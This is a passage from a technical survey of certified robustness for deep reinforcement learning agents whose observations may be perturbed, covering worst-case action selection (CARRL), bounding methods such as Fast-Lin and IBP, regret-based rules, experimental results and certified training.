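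Q(a1) − Q(a2) = 1 − 1.25·h1 − 0.75·h2.

Neither ReLU can output a negative number, so this difference is at most 1. Choosing a slope of 0 for both lower lines gives that bound. With Fast-Lin's fixed slopes, the bound is 1 − s1 − 0.25·s2, which reaches 2.25 at the corner s1 = s2 = −1.

| How the agent bounds the loss of choosing a2 | Certificate |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, Fast-Lin | 2.5 |
| Difference, Fast-Lin | 2.25 |
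| Separate bounds, optimised slopes | 1.5 |
| Difference, optimised slopes | 1 |
| Largest actual loss | 1 |

Subtracting before bounding helps because the two Q-values depend on the same hidden units, so their shared parts cancel. For instance, if both actions lose value when a pedestrian is close, the common loss disappears from the difference. Nothing cancels when one action has a constant value.

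With more than two actions, the certificate is the largest upper bound on Q(other) − Q(chosen) across the other actions, or zero if all the bounds are negative. The robot with eleven headings needs ten differences, which add ten rows to the final backward pass. It still needs the separate lower bounds on the Q-values to choose a heading.

### Certifying that the nominal action is right

For each other action, we can compute an upper bound on how far its Q-value can exceed that of the chosen action. If all these bounds are zero or negative, the chosen action is the best one at every state in the input set. Zhang and colleagues apply this test to the nominal action in their work on Q-networks for Atari games.

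They place the box around the true state and test whether any observation in it could change the agent's choice. An operating agent must place the box around its observation instead, but the calculation is the same. If no point in the box changes the choice, the nominal action is also the best one for the unknown true state. The exact worst-case rule would then make the same choice, because an action that is at least as good as the others everywhere in the box cannot have a lower minimum than they do.

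The test rarely succeeds unless the network's bounds are tight. With errors of one grey level per pixel, Zhang and colleagues could certify none of the actions of ordinary Q-networks in four games. When they included the computed bounds in training, they certified 100 percent of the actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. A Pong network that they instead trained against attacks kept its perfect score when attacked, but they could certify none of its actions. A low certification rate can therefore result from loose bounds as well as from a fragile agent.

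*CAMP in the Odyssey* obtains an action certificate without relaxing any ReLUs. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) starts from each action's average Q-value when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the observation. It rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1, using known limits on the Q-values. If p is the rescaled average of the top action and r that of the runner-up, the top action keeps its place under any L2 error of at most

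(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(r)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, this radius is about 0.29σ. A ball of that radius contains a box with an epsilon of 0.29σ divided by the square root of the number of inputs, so the method suits box-shaped sets with many inputs poorly.

When an agent can't certify its nominal action, it still needs a rule such as CARRL's to choose one.

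### Penalising sensitivity

Everett and colleagues also propose a rule that prefers actions with a narrow range of Q-values. It takes the action with the highest value of

Q_low − λ·(Q_up − Q_low),

where λ is a number that the designer chooses. Setting λ to 0 gives CARRL. As λ grows, the rule pays less and less attention to how good an action is, until it simply takes the one whose Q-value varies least.

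This can lead to a poor choice even with exact bounds. In the example with a constant action worth 0.5, a1 ranges from 1 to 3 and scores 1 − 2λ. For any λ above 0.25, the rule chooses the constant action, although a1 is better at every state. A narrow range is useful when predictability matters in its own right, such as when other road users must anticipate a robot's movements. If the Q-values already include everything that matters, the penalty has no clear justification.

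### Minimising the worst-case regret

Another option is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best action for the true state. Decision theorists call the loss relative to the best action regret, and they call this rule minimax regret. The agent computes a difference certificate for every action and takes the action with the smallest one.

At an epsilon of 1, a1 can lose up to 1.5 in the worked network and a2 up to 1, so this rule agrees with the worst-case rule. At an epsilon of 0.75, the two rules disagree:

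| Action | Exact worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| a2 | 1.625 | 1 |

The worst-case rule chooses a2 because its guaranteed value is 0.125 higher, but minimax regret chooses a1 because a2 is worth one point less than the best action whenever both ReLUs are off. As epsilon grows, the worst-case rule switches to a2 at epsilon = 2/3, and minimax regret switches at epsilon = 0.8.

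*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) makes the same case for planning with an uncertain model of the environment, describing minimax regret as less conservative than optimising the worst-case value but still robust. The advantage is clearest when some states lead to a bad outcome whatever the action. Suppose that in one possible position of the pedestrian, the robot will hit her whatever it does. Every action then has nearly the same poor worst case, so the worst-case rule gives little basis for choosing among them. The regret in that position is close to zero for every action, so under minimax regret the choice depends mainly on the positions where the robot can still avoid a collision.

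Minimising regret can also be less vulnerable to loose bounds. With the constant action worth 0.5, Fast-Lin limits the regret of a1 to 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and that of the constant action to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. An agent that minimises these limits correctly takes a1, while CARRL chooses the wrong action from the same Fast-Lin bounds. But minimax regret needs a bound for every ordered pair of actions, or 110 for eleven headings. Adding an action that the agent would never take can also change its choice between the others.

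*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) defines regret differently, as a policy's value without an attacker minus its value under attack. The aim is to minimise the largest regret over all attackers. This is hard to do directly because there can be infinitely many attackers. Q-learning also requires the best policy for the whole task to contain the best policy for its later steps, and under this definition it need not. The paper therefore uses a simpler measure, which sums over time the difference between the reward at the observed state and the lowest reward the same action could earn at any nearby state.

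For a single decision, with Q-values in place of rewards, this measure is 2 for a1, 0.5 for a2 and 0 for any action whose Q-value is constant, even if that value is low. It is therefore closer to a sensitivity penalty than to regret against the best action. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their Q-learning version can perform worse when there is no attacker. To address this, they train another network to choose between the action with the highest value and the one with the lowest regret.

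### Why a policy's outputs are harder to use

Many agents have a policy network instead of a Q-network. A policy network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Everett and colleagues suggest computing a lower bound on each logit and taking the action with the highest bound. An agent that needs random choices can apply softmax to the lower bounds and draw an action from the resulting probabilities. Logits are network outputs, so bounding them requires no new mathematics.

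What the bounds mean is less clear, because a logit is not a value. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits at the same state, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. The worst-case rule, however, compares logits from different states. Suppose the true state is either X or Y:

| | Logits at X | Logits at Y | Lowest logits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | a1: 3, a2: 2 | a1: 0, a2: 1 | a1: 0, a2: 1 | a2 |
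| With 5 added to both logits at Y | a1: 3, a2: 2 | a1: 5, a2: 6 | a1: 3, a2: 2 | a1 |

The two networks define the same policy. Both give a1 a probability of 73 percent at X and 27 percent at Y, but the worst-case rule picks a different action for each network.

Bounding the probabilities, or the differences between logits, removes this ambiguity. But a probability still doesn't measure how bad an action would be. A policy may give a 1 percent probability both to an action that is slightly slower than the best one and to an action that causes a crash. Soft Actor-Critic, which Everett and colleagues use as their example, is a partial exception. It rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, and at the optimum the difference between two logits is proportional to the difference between the Q-values. It also trains Q-networks alongside the policy. If the designer keeps one after training,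 CARRL can use its outputs directly, and the certificate again bounds Q-values.

### What continuous actions require

CARRL compares a finite list of actions, but a steering angle or motor torque can take infinitely many values. Everett and colleagues leave this case open. A Q-network for continuous actions usually takes the action as an extra input and has a single output. The earlier methods can still bound the Q-value of any one action if epsilon is set to zero for the action input. The difficult part is finding the action with the highest Q_low.

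The simplest approach is to test a grid of actions. With ten settings per motor, one motor requires ten bounds and six motors require a million. A gradient search scales better, because the computed bound changes smoothly enough with the action for an optimiser to improve it step by step. Each Q_low is a sound bound for the action it was computed for, so the agent can stop searching at any time, although it may miss a better action.

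Branch and bound can rule out whole ranges of actions:

1. Find a good action by any method and note its Q_low.
2. Divide the remaining actions into ranges.
3. For each range, fix one possible state and compute an upper bound on the Q-value there over all actions in the range.
4. Discard the range if this upper bound is below the Q_low from step 1, since no action in it can have a better worst case. Otherwise, divide it further.

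A certificate also requires an upper bound on the Q-value, taken jointly over all states in the input set and all permitted actions. Subtracting the chosen action's Q_low from this bound gives a limit on the loss, though probably a loose one, because so many inputs vary at once.

Agents with continuous actions often have a network that outputs the action directly. Zhang and colleagues bound how far this output can move when the observation changes within its box. On five simulated robot tasks, their training made these bounds a few times smaller than those of ordinary agents. But even if the steering angle is guaranteed to change by at most two degrees, that could still be enough to hit something. Passing the range of angles to a Q-network would give a lower bound on the value of the agent's action, but the agent would still have to search for a better one.

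### Is the worst case too cautious?

Belaire and colleagues object that rules that maximise the minimum value "can be extremely conservative". The strongest evidence comes from Venkatesh and colleagues, who tested the worst-case rule on a 25-cell grid with a goal and a bomb. Even without an attacker, their agent used up its 1,000-step limit in about 70 percent of episodes. With the nominal rule and the same Q-values, it typically reached the goal. They computed the minimum exactly over the possible cells, so loose bounds did not cause this.

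The size of the input set was part of the problem. An error of one cell is large on such a small grid, and many cells have a neighbourhood that includes a cell next to the bomb. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, note that the worst state an agent considers can be up to twice epsilon from the true one. In the worked network, for example, the true s1 may be −1 while the agent guards against 1. They therefore keep only the states consistent with earlier observations and actions. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, this raised the average score on Sun and Zheng's continuous grid from −71 to 176. But on the 25-cell grid, the agent already used its history and was still too cautious.

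The rule itself also adds caution, because it judges each action at that action's own worst state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem in training, where policies become overly conservative when attackers can choose a separate disturbance for every state and action. Sun and Zheng mention averaging over the possible states as an alternative. If every state in the worked network's square is equally likely, a1 averages 2.33 and a2 averages 2, so an agent that uses averages takes a1.

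Whether that is better depends on the source of the error. Venkatesh and colleagues defend the minimum because an average mixes a bad state with harmless ones, while an attacker can pick the bad one. This is a good argument when there is an attacker, but a much weaker one for ordinary sensor noise, which rarely pushes every component to its limit in the most harmful direction. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies an objective with adjustable risk aversion, which avoids choosing between the average and the minimum.

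A simpler compromise is to mix the two values. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a training method called WocaR-RL that combines a worst-case action value with the ordinary one. An agent could do the same when it acts, by giving Q_low a weight w and the Q-value at the observed state a weight of 1 − w. Venkatesh and colleagues instead suggest using the worst-case rule only when many states are still possible or the best actions have similar Q-values. The second condition can miss a risk. In the worked network, a1 leads by one point at the observed state but can still lose 1.5 at another state in the box. A bound on the difference between the actions' Q-values would reveal that risk.

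The weight w makes explicit how much Q-value at the observed input the designer will give up for a better worst case. In the worked network, choosing a2 lowers the Q-value by 1 if the sensors are right and raises the exact worst case by 0.5. The mixed rule with exact bounds therefore takes a2 only when w is above two thirds, which means the designer cares more than twice as much about the worst case as about the observed one. That may be reasonable for a robot near a pedestrian, but it probably isn't for one choosing between two empty corridors. The agent can report a certificate for the action it takes, whatever the weight.

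## What experiments with worst-case action selection found

A designer can't tell from a guaranteed Q-value at each step how often the agent will reach its goal, so Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on three simulated tasks: steering past a pedestrian, balancing a pole on a cart, and playing the Atari game Pong. In each task they disturbed the observations and varied the epsilon that the agent assumed, starting from zero. At zero the agent follows the nominal rule, which served as the baseline.

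### Steering past a pedestrian

The robot moves at 1 m/s and chooses among eleven heading changes, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. The reward is 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for running out of time. Its Q-network has two layers of 64 units. During training, the pedestrian followed a mix of behaviours, and in some of them she made way for the robot. In the main tests, she walked straight to her own goal. Only her two position coordinates contained errors, and each result is an average of 100 trials across five random seeds.

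With the nominal rule, collisions rose steeply as the errors grew. Raising the assumed epsilon reduced collisions under both attack and random noise. The reward also rose until epsilon reached about 0.1 m, but fell sharply beyond about 0.2 m. With an epsilon of 2 m, the robot fled from the pedestrian even when its observations were correct.

Neither the collision rate nor the average reward is enough alone. A robot that always runs away never collides but earns an average reward of 0, while one that reaches its goal in half the trials and collides in the other half earns 0.375, which is fairly high despite the many collisions.

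Some of the improvement came when the guarantee did not apply. In an example from Lütjens and colleagues, random errors of up to 0.4 m led the nominal robot into a collision, while a CARRL robot with an epsilon of 0.1 m got past without colliding. Such errors stay within 0.1 m in both coordinates only about 6 percent of the time. At the other steps, the true position was outside the input set, so Q_low was not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the Q-value there. The rule probably helped by making the robot generally keep its distance.

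Keeping a distance also helped against a pedestrian who tried to cause a collision. In this test the observations were correct, but once a second the pedestrian chose at random whether to head for her own goal or for the robot's predicted position. A larger epsilon again reduced collisions, although CARRL's guarantees don't cover how other people behave. Reward increased less than it did with false observations.

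### CartPole and Pong

In CartPole, the reward is the number of steps, up to 200, before the pole tips more than 12 degrees. Everett and colleagues used the same epsilon for all four inputs. An attack limited to 0.075 cut the nominal agent's average reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with an epsilon of 0.1 brought it back to 200. This epsilon is larger than the attack's limit, so the input set contained the true state.

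Random errors of up to 0.5 reduced the nominal reward to 145. The best epsilon under attack was close to the attack's limit, but under random noise it was smaller than the largest possible error. The attack always uses its full limit, whereas most random errors are well below their maximum. In the first version of the work, an epsilon of 0.05 raised the reward from 141 to 180 under random errors of up to 0.25. All four errors would stay within 0.05 only about once in 600 steps, so here too the guarantee did not cover almost all of the steps.

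The CartPole network has two layers of four units. Its eight ReLUs allow at most 256 on/off combinations, few enough to compute exact worst cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how CARRL would perform on larger networks, where the bounds are looser.

The Pong network is much larger, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, but that experiment did not use relaxations. The agent instead ran the network on every possible shift of the ball, so the results are no evidence that linear relaxations are tight enough for image networks. The defence also relied on knowing that the attacker would move only the ball, and only downwards, which a real defender is unlikely to know.

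The Pong results help explain the excess caution. Over 50 games per setting, average reward peaked when the assumed shift was about equal to the real one and fell when the agent assumed a larger shift. The worst cases were exact, so loose bounds cannot be the only reason a large epsilon hurts performance.

### Computing time and tighter bounds

The bounds were cheap to compute on these small networks. The table gives the average time per decision on one desktop processor.

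| Task | Nominal rule | CARRL |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 2 actions | 0.24 ms | 0.68 ms |
| Pedestrian, 11 actions | 0.30 ms | 1.85 ms |

In the pedestrian task, CARRL's decision time had a standard deviation of 1.62 ms, so some decisions probably took several milliseconds. A controller with a fixed deadline must allow for these slower decisions. The first version took about 20 ms per decision because it ran the whole calculation once for each heading.

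Everett and colleagues also replaced Fast-Lin's bounds with those from the full linear program in the pedestrian task. For epsilons below 0.1, the two versions chose the same heading at more than 99 percent of steps over 60 episodes. Their choices diverged at larger epsilons, as Fast-Lin's bounds became looser, but their rewards stayed similar. Fast-Lin did slightly better when the assumed epsilon was too small and slightly worse when it was too large, as one would expect if loose bounds act like a somewhat larger epsilon.

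This is good evidence that a linear program isn't worth the extra computation for this network at small epsilons. It is weaker evidence that CARRL matches the exact worst-case rule, because the linear program's bounds are also below the exact values. Since only two coordinates were uncertain, Everett and colleagues could check how loose the bounds were by sampling the possible positions densely. In one example with a large box, the lowest Q-value they found for the rightmost heading was 0.3, and Fast-Lin's lower bound was 0.16. In the two examples they plotted, treating the pedestrian as wide enough to fill the whole box gave Q-values even lower than the certified bounds.

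### An attack aimed at the wrong agent

The attacks on the pedestrian and CartPole agents were weaker than the word "adversarial" suggests. Everett and colleagues used a one-step gradient method:

1. Find the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state.
2. Compute the direction in which a small change to each input would make the nominal rule more likely to choose that action.
3. Move every uncertain input by its full epsilon in that direction.

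A single step uses only the network's slope at the true state, so it can miss a worse observation elsewhere in the box. More importantly, the method assumes that the agent follows the nominal rule, so the experiments tested CARRL against false observations designed for a different agent.

An adaptive attack would take CARRL's action-selection rule into account. The attacker would work out which action CARRL would take for each false observation within the attack's limit, then report the observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state. If the bounds are sound and epsilon is large enough, this attack cannot push the chosen action's Q-value below its certified minimum, but it can exploit the agent's caution to make it choose a worse action.

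In the worked network, an attack that cannot change the nominal rule's choice can make the worst-case rule choose the worse action. Suppose the true state is s1 = 0, s2 = 0, where a1 is worth 3 and a2 is worth 2, and both the attacker's limit and the agent's epsilon are 0.35. No observation within that limit makes the nominal rule choose a2. But if the attacker reports s1 = 0.35, s2 = 0, the exact worst cases over the agent's box are 1.6 for a1 and 1.825 for a2, so the worst-case rule chooses a2 and gets 2 instead of 3. The guarantee still holds, because 2 is above the worst case of 1.825.

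An attacker can also plan ahead. Sun and Zheng explain that once the agent's rule is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's. A designer can therefore train an attacker against any agent, including a cautious one. Everett and colleagues say that defending against attackers who plan several steps ahead is an open problem.

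Results can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Venkatesh and colleagues tested an ordinary Q-network agent on a small map where it must reach gold and avoid bombs. A ten-step gradient attack left its average score at 4.1, the same as with no attack. Another attack tried 32 false observations at each step and used the one that led the agent to the worst action for the true state, which cut the average score to −20.8. Attackers trained against the agent cut the score to −18.1.

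Trained attackers are now a common test for policy networks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) uses six attacks on simulated robots, two of which involve a trained attacker. But for Q-networks on Atari games, it uses two attacks that only try to make the learned best action less likely, and neither would directly target the worst-case rule.

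CARRL has also influenced work with a different aim. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) describes CARRL as a way to make an agent more robust at test time, but its own method certifies the total reward of an episode. Sun and Zheng's work and the later study by Venkatesh and colleagues are more useful sources for tests of worst-case action selection against stronger attackers.

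### Using past observations to narrow the possibilities

Unlike CARRL, Sun and Zheng's agent remembers which states its earlier observations and actions allow. It updates this set, called its belief, as follows:

1. Start with the box around the first observation.
2. After each action, replace the set with all the states that the action could have led to.
3. When the next observation arrives, keep only the states within epsilon of it.

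Suppose a robot in a corridor measures its position to within 1 m. It reads 4 m, so it must be between 3 m and 5 m. It moves forward exactly 2 m, which puts it between 5 m and 7 m. If the next reading is 7.5 m, that reading alone puts the robot between 6.5 m and 8.5 m. The two ranges overlap only from 6.5 m to 7 m, which is a quarter as wide as the range from that reading alone.

But if the second reading is 6 m, the range stays at 5 m to 7 m. A perfect sensor could give readings of 4 m and 6 m, but so could one that is always wrong by the same amount. An attacker can therefore stop the range from shrinking by keeping the error constant.

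If the agent knows how its actions change the state and computes the set exactly, the set always contains the true state. Exact sets take too much computation when there are many continuous inputs, so Sun and Zheng used learned approximations. For a two-dimensional map, a recurrent network generates 30 possible states. For Atari games, a diffusion model, a type of network that removes noise from images, generates four cleaned-up versions of the screen. The agent then takes the action with the highest minimum Q-value over these candidates. Neither network is guaranteed to include the true state among them, so this minimum isn't a certified bound.

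Sun and Zheng also build the worst case into training. Q-learning moves each Q-value towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next state. That value is normally the highest Q-value of any action there. Pessimistic Q-learning instead finds each action's lowest Q-value over the states that the agent would consider possible, and uses the highest of these.

On the map, where finding gold earns 200 points, an ordinary agent averaged 157 without an attack. Attacks with a limit of 0.5 reduced its average to −53 when they used a gradient method and to −36 when they used a trained attacker. The pessimistic agent averaged 176 and 177 under the same attacks. Against a third attack the scores were 114 and 98, with standard deviations above 100, so that difference means little. Each average covers only ten episodes.

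Sun and Zheng then tested the two parts of the defence separately:

| Agent | Map, gradient attack | Pong, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule without the learned candidates | −71 | −21 |
| One estimated state, nominal rule | 46 | 18.8 |
| Both parts | 176 | 19.3 |

On the map, the agent needed both the cleaning step and the worst-case rule. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, cleaning the image produced nearly all of the improvement, and the worst-case rule added less than the variation between games. The first row is not a fair test of CARRL on images, because that agent took its minimum over random samples from the box. With thousands of pixels, such samples are unlikely to come close to the worst case.

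Cleaning works well in Pong because the attack produces images that never occur in the game. For example, a white bar on the screen always has the same grey level in the game, and the attack changes that level. An attacker who moved the ball, as in Everett and colleagues' experiment, would produce a normal image, and a cleaning network would be unlikely to alter it. Cleaning is also slow. The original version handled 6.6 frames per second and a faster one 93, compared with more than 500 for defences that act only during training.

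Pessimistic training also has a less settled theory than ordinary Q-learning. Sun and Zheng give a three-state example in which one update moves two sets of Q-values further apart, so training may never converge. They also prove a bound on how much value the agent loses compared with the best agent that faces no attack. The bound grows in proportion to epsilon, but it is too loose to help a designer choose epsilon because it includes the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 when γ is 0.99.

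### Separating the training from the choice of action

Sun and Zheng's agent considers the worst case both in training and when choosing actions. If the training alone made the Q-network robust, a designer could train it pessimistically and then use the nominal rule, which takes less computation. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this with a variant called pessimistic-behaviour, greedy-target Q-learning (PB-GT). During training, a PB-GT agent faces attacks and chooses actions by their worst-case Q-values, but it learns from the ordinary target. They then tested both trained agents with each action rule, so that they could change the rule without changing the Q-values.

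Venkatesh and colleagues' first task was the 25-cell grid described earlier, where the attacker can misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent loses a point per step, gains 10 for the gold and loses 10 for the bomb. They trained 21 attackers and repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds. For the last column, they took each seed's lowest score across the 21 attackers and a run with no attack.

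| Training | Action rule | No attack | Attackers trained against this agent type | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nominal | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Nominal | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Nominal | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Switching from the nominal to the worst-case rule improved the lowest score on 90 percent of seeds for the pessimistic agent and on 76 percent for the PB-GT agent. When both agents used the worst-case rule, pessimistic training improved the lowest score on 65 percent of seeds, and the average improvement was smaller. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the rule used at test time.

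However, even the highest of the minimum scores in the table is a failure, because an agent that wanders this grid until the 1,000-step limit scores about −1,000. The result also depends on the column. When each agent faced the attackers trained against its own type, the PB-GT agent did slightly worse with the worst-case rule than with the nominal one.

The attackers in that comparison could see which states a worst-case agent still considered possible. With the worst-case rule, the pessimistic agent averaged −435 against them and −159 against attackers without this knowledge. A test with only the less informed attackers would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

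The same agent did worse without an attacker, scoring −687. The corridor example suggests that this is because correct observations often leave several positions possible, while an attacker's changing errors can rule some of them out. The agent had an average of 3.6 cells to consider without an attack and 2.5 with one.

The second task gives clearer support. It uses the small map mentioned above, with continuous positions and an epsilon of 0.25, half the length of one move. The agent computes a box that always contains its true position, using exact knowledge of how it moves. The table compares the two rules on the same trained networks, over five seeds:

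| Training | Action rule | No attack | Search over 32 false observations | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Nominal | 4.4 | −15.4 | −15.1 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| PB-GT | Nominal | 4.6 | −17.0 | −17.6 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The worst-case rule improved the score under both attacks on all five seeds, and pessimistic training added no measurable benefit. The trained attackers could not see the agent's box, and an attacker that could might do more damage, though the search attack did use the agent's actual rule.

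Memory was essential on this map. A pessimistic agent that used only the box around its latest observation, as CARRL does, scored −26 under the search attack and −0.6 with no attack. Venkatesh and colleagues also trained that agent without memory, so its poor score may partly reflect worse Q-values. Still, the study mainly supports the worst-case rule combined with a shrinking set of possible states, so the good results may not extend to CARRL.

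### An ordinary network with a new action rule

The closest test to Everett and colleagues' setup used CartPole with a limit of 500 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues took ordinary Q-networks with two layers of 128 units and changed only the action rule. With an epsilon of 0.05, random errors reduced the nominal agent's average score from 500 to 291, and a search over 32 false observations reduced it to 300. With the worst-case rule and a box narrowed by past observations, the average stayed at 500 in both tests. The networks had received no robust training, so the improvement must have come from how the agent chose its actions.

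In most of these experiments, the agent evaluated the Q-network at 16 points in the box and took the lowest value, rather than computing a certified bound. The true minimum can lie between those points, so this method can overestimate the worst-case Q-value, which Fast-Lin's lower bound never does. A variant that used an interval minimum instead also scored 500 in both tests, which suggests that sound bounds can work here too.

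The 16-point search took 1.14 ms per decision, about 34 times as long as the nominal rule. On the 25-cell grid the worst-case rule took about 7 times as long, and on the continuous map a little over twice as long. These ratios depend on the search each agent used, so they don't predict how long Fast-Lin or IBP would take on the same networks.

Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers against the worst-case agent on CartPole, but none of them made the pole fall during training, so they never learned from a success. The agent's scores against these attackers therefore don't show whether a better attacker exists.

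Simpler attacks also exposed weaknesses in both agents. When constant errors affected only the two pole sensors, the worst of nine errors reduced the nominal agent's average to 179 and the worst-case agent's to 429. In a smaller test with two seeds, Venkatesh and colleagues doubled epsilon to 0.1. The worst constant error reduced the nominal agent to 11 steps and the worst-case agent to 140. But applying the most harmful error separately at each step reduced the worst-case agent to 191 steps, while the nominal agent still reached 500. At an epsilon of 0.15, the worst constant error brought both agents below 20 steps.

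## Training a network so that its bounds stay tight

The worst-case rule did well on ordinary Q-networks in some of those experiments, but the networks were small. On a larger network, the quickly computed bounds may be too loose to rank the actions sensibly. The agent can spend time tightening them at every decision, or the designer can train the network once so that its quickly computed bounds are already close to exact. Researchers call this certified training. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoid the term in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* because training certifies nothing about inputs the network has not yet received. The agent still has to compute a bound for each new observation, and training only makes that bound more likely to be useful.

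### Why ordinary training leaves bounds loose

Ordinary training fits the outputs at individual inputs and does not favour weights that make the outputs easy to bound. Take a layer with 100 inputs and weights of 0.1 or −0.1 with random signs. If every input may be off by r, each unit's interval has a radius of 10r, which is exact. Under IBP, a second layer of this kind gives a radius of 100r, and a third gives 1,000r. But an input's error reaches each output along many paths, and their effects mostly cancel. If we ignore the ReLUs and multiply the weight matrices together, a typical output can move by only about 8r after either two or three layers. IBP's interval is therefore about 12 times too wide after two layers and 125 times too wide after three.

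Backward substitution keeps track of this cancellation, but it adds an error at every unstable ReLU. A larger epsilon makes more ReLUs unstable and widens the relaxation of each one.

Changing the network itself can remove the looseness. Suppose training replaced the worked network's formula for a1 with 3 − ReLU(2·s1). The true range over the box would still be 1 to 3, but IBP's lower bound would be exactly 1 instead of −1. The new network would be less accurate, however. At s1 = 0, s2 = 1, it gives a1 a value of 3, while the original gives it 2.

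### Putting the bounds into the loss

Gowal and colleagues train image classifiers on a mixture of two losses:

loss = κ·(loss on the ordinary outputs) + (1 − κ)·(loss on the worst-case outputs).

IBP gives the worst-case outputs, which are the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. The second loss is small only if the correct class still has the highest value among these outputs by a clear margin. IBP uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, so gradient descent can reduce this loss as it does the ordinary one.

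During training, epsilon grows slowly from 0 to its target, while κ falls from 1 to ½. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase in epsilon necessary, probably because the early intervals mostly reflect the size of the weights. If epsilon were large from the start, the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to shrink all the weights, leaving a network that gives nearly the same output for every input. Gowal and colleagues also found that training with a final epsilon larger than the one the network will face in use sometimes improved generalisation.

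Their accuracy figures from 2018 are out of date, but they show how far a network can adapt to the bound. On digit classifiers trained for large input errors (an epsilon of 0.3), IBP alone failed to certify 8.21 percent of the test images. A far slower exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image, failed on 8.05 percent. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255, where IBP failed on 55.9 percent and the solver on 50.0 percent.

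### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with IBP gave Gowal and colleagues lower certified error rates on most of their tests than training with the dual bounds of Wong and Kolter, even though the dual bounds are usually much tighter on an ordinary network. At an epsilon of 0.3 on handwritten digits, IBP training cut the best published rate from 19.3 to 8.05 percent. The exception was CIFAR-10 at the small epsilon of 2/255, where the dual method did better.

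IBP's speed is part of the explanation. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and two minutes with a faster version of the dual method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train larger networks and try more settings with IBP. They could not run the dual method on their largest network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

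A tighter relaxation can also make the loss harder to minimise. CROWN's rule switches the slope of a lower line from 1 to 0 when u falls below |l|. In the worked network with limits of 0.2 for s1 and 1 for s2, u equals |l| for both ReLUs, and CROWN's lower bound for a2 is 1.45. Subtracting 0.001 from the input of each ReLU switches both slopes, and the bound jumps to about 1.70. Gradient descent works poorly on a loss with such jumps, and IBP's limits have none.

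The puzzle also appears in Q-networks, though less clearly. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their method, RADIAL, once with IBP and once with CROWN-IBP, which uses backward substitution for the final bounds. On the Atari game RoadRunner, the IBP version scored 44,445 under attack and the CROWN-IBP version 34,160. On Freeway, the CROWN-IBP version was slightly better, with 34.0 against 33.4. The choice of loss matters too. An older method, SA-DQN, scored 0 on BankHeist when they trained it with IBP, although it does well there with CROWN-IBP. Recent work still varies, and of the two applications at the end of this section, one uses IBP and the other uses a tighter relaxation.

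### What the training should protect

Unlike a classifier, a Q-network has no correct label for each training input, so Zhang and colleagues began by modeling the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, an attacker shows the agent a state it picks from a set around the true state. The agent chooses its action from this observation, but the environment responds to that action according to the true state.

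They showed that this small change removes a basic property of reinforcement learning, that some policy is best from every starting state. Their example has three states and two actions, and the attacker can report any state. The first action gives a reward of 1 in state 1, and the second gives a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary best policy has a value of 100 from every state, but the attacker can make it choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to 0. Choosing at random has a value of 50 from every state, whatever the attacker reports. Always taking the second action has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, so no policy is best from all three states.

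Zhang and colleagues also proved that the value an attacker can remove is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within the set. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Because the nominal rule takes one action with certainty, the loss is zero if no attack changes the action anywhere, and otherwise the limit is far too large to be useful. They therefore train the network to keep its preferred action throughout the box.

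*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) goes further and assumes that an attack never moves the state to one where a different action is truly best. The ordinary optimal policy is then also optimal under attack, so robustness need not reduce reward. The paper argues that exceptions are rare in complex tasks. The assumption is plausible for Atari games, since changing each pixel by one grey level does not move any object on the screen. It is much less plausible when a pedestrian may be half a metre from where she appears to be. A network trained to prefer a1 everywhere in the worked network's square would be wrong in about 30 percent of it.

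### Penalising a change of action

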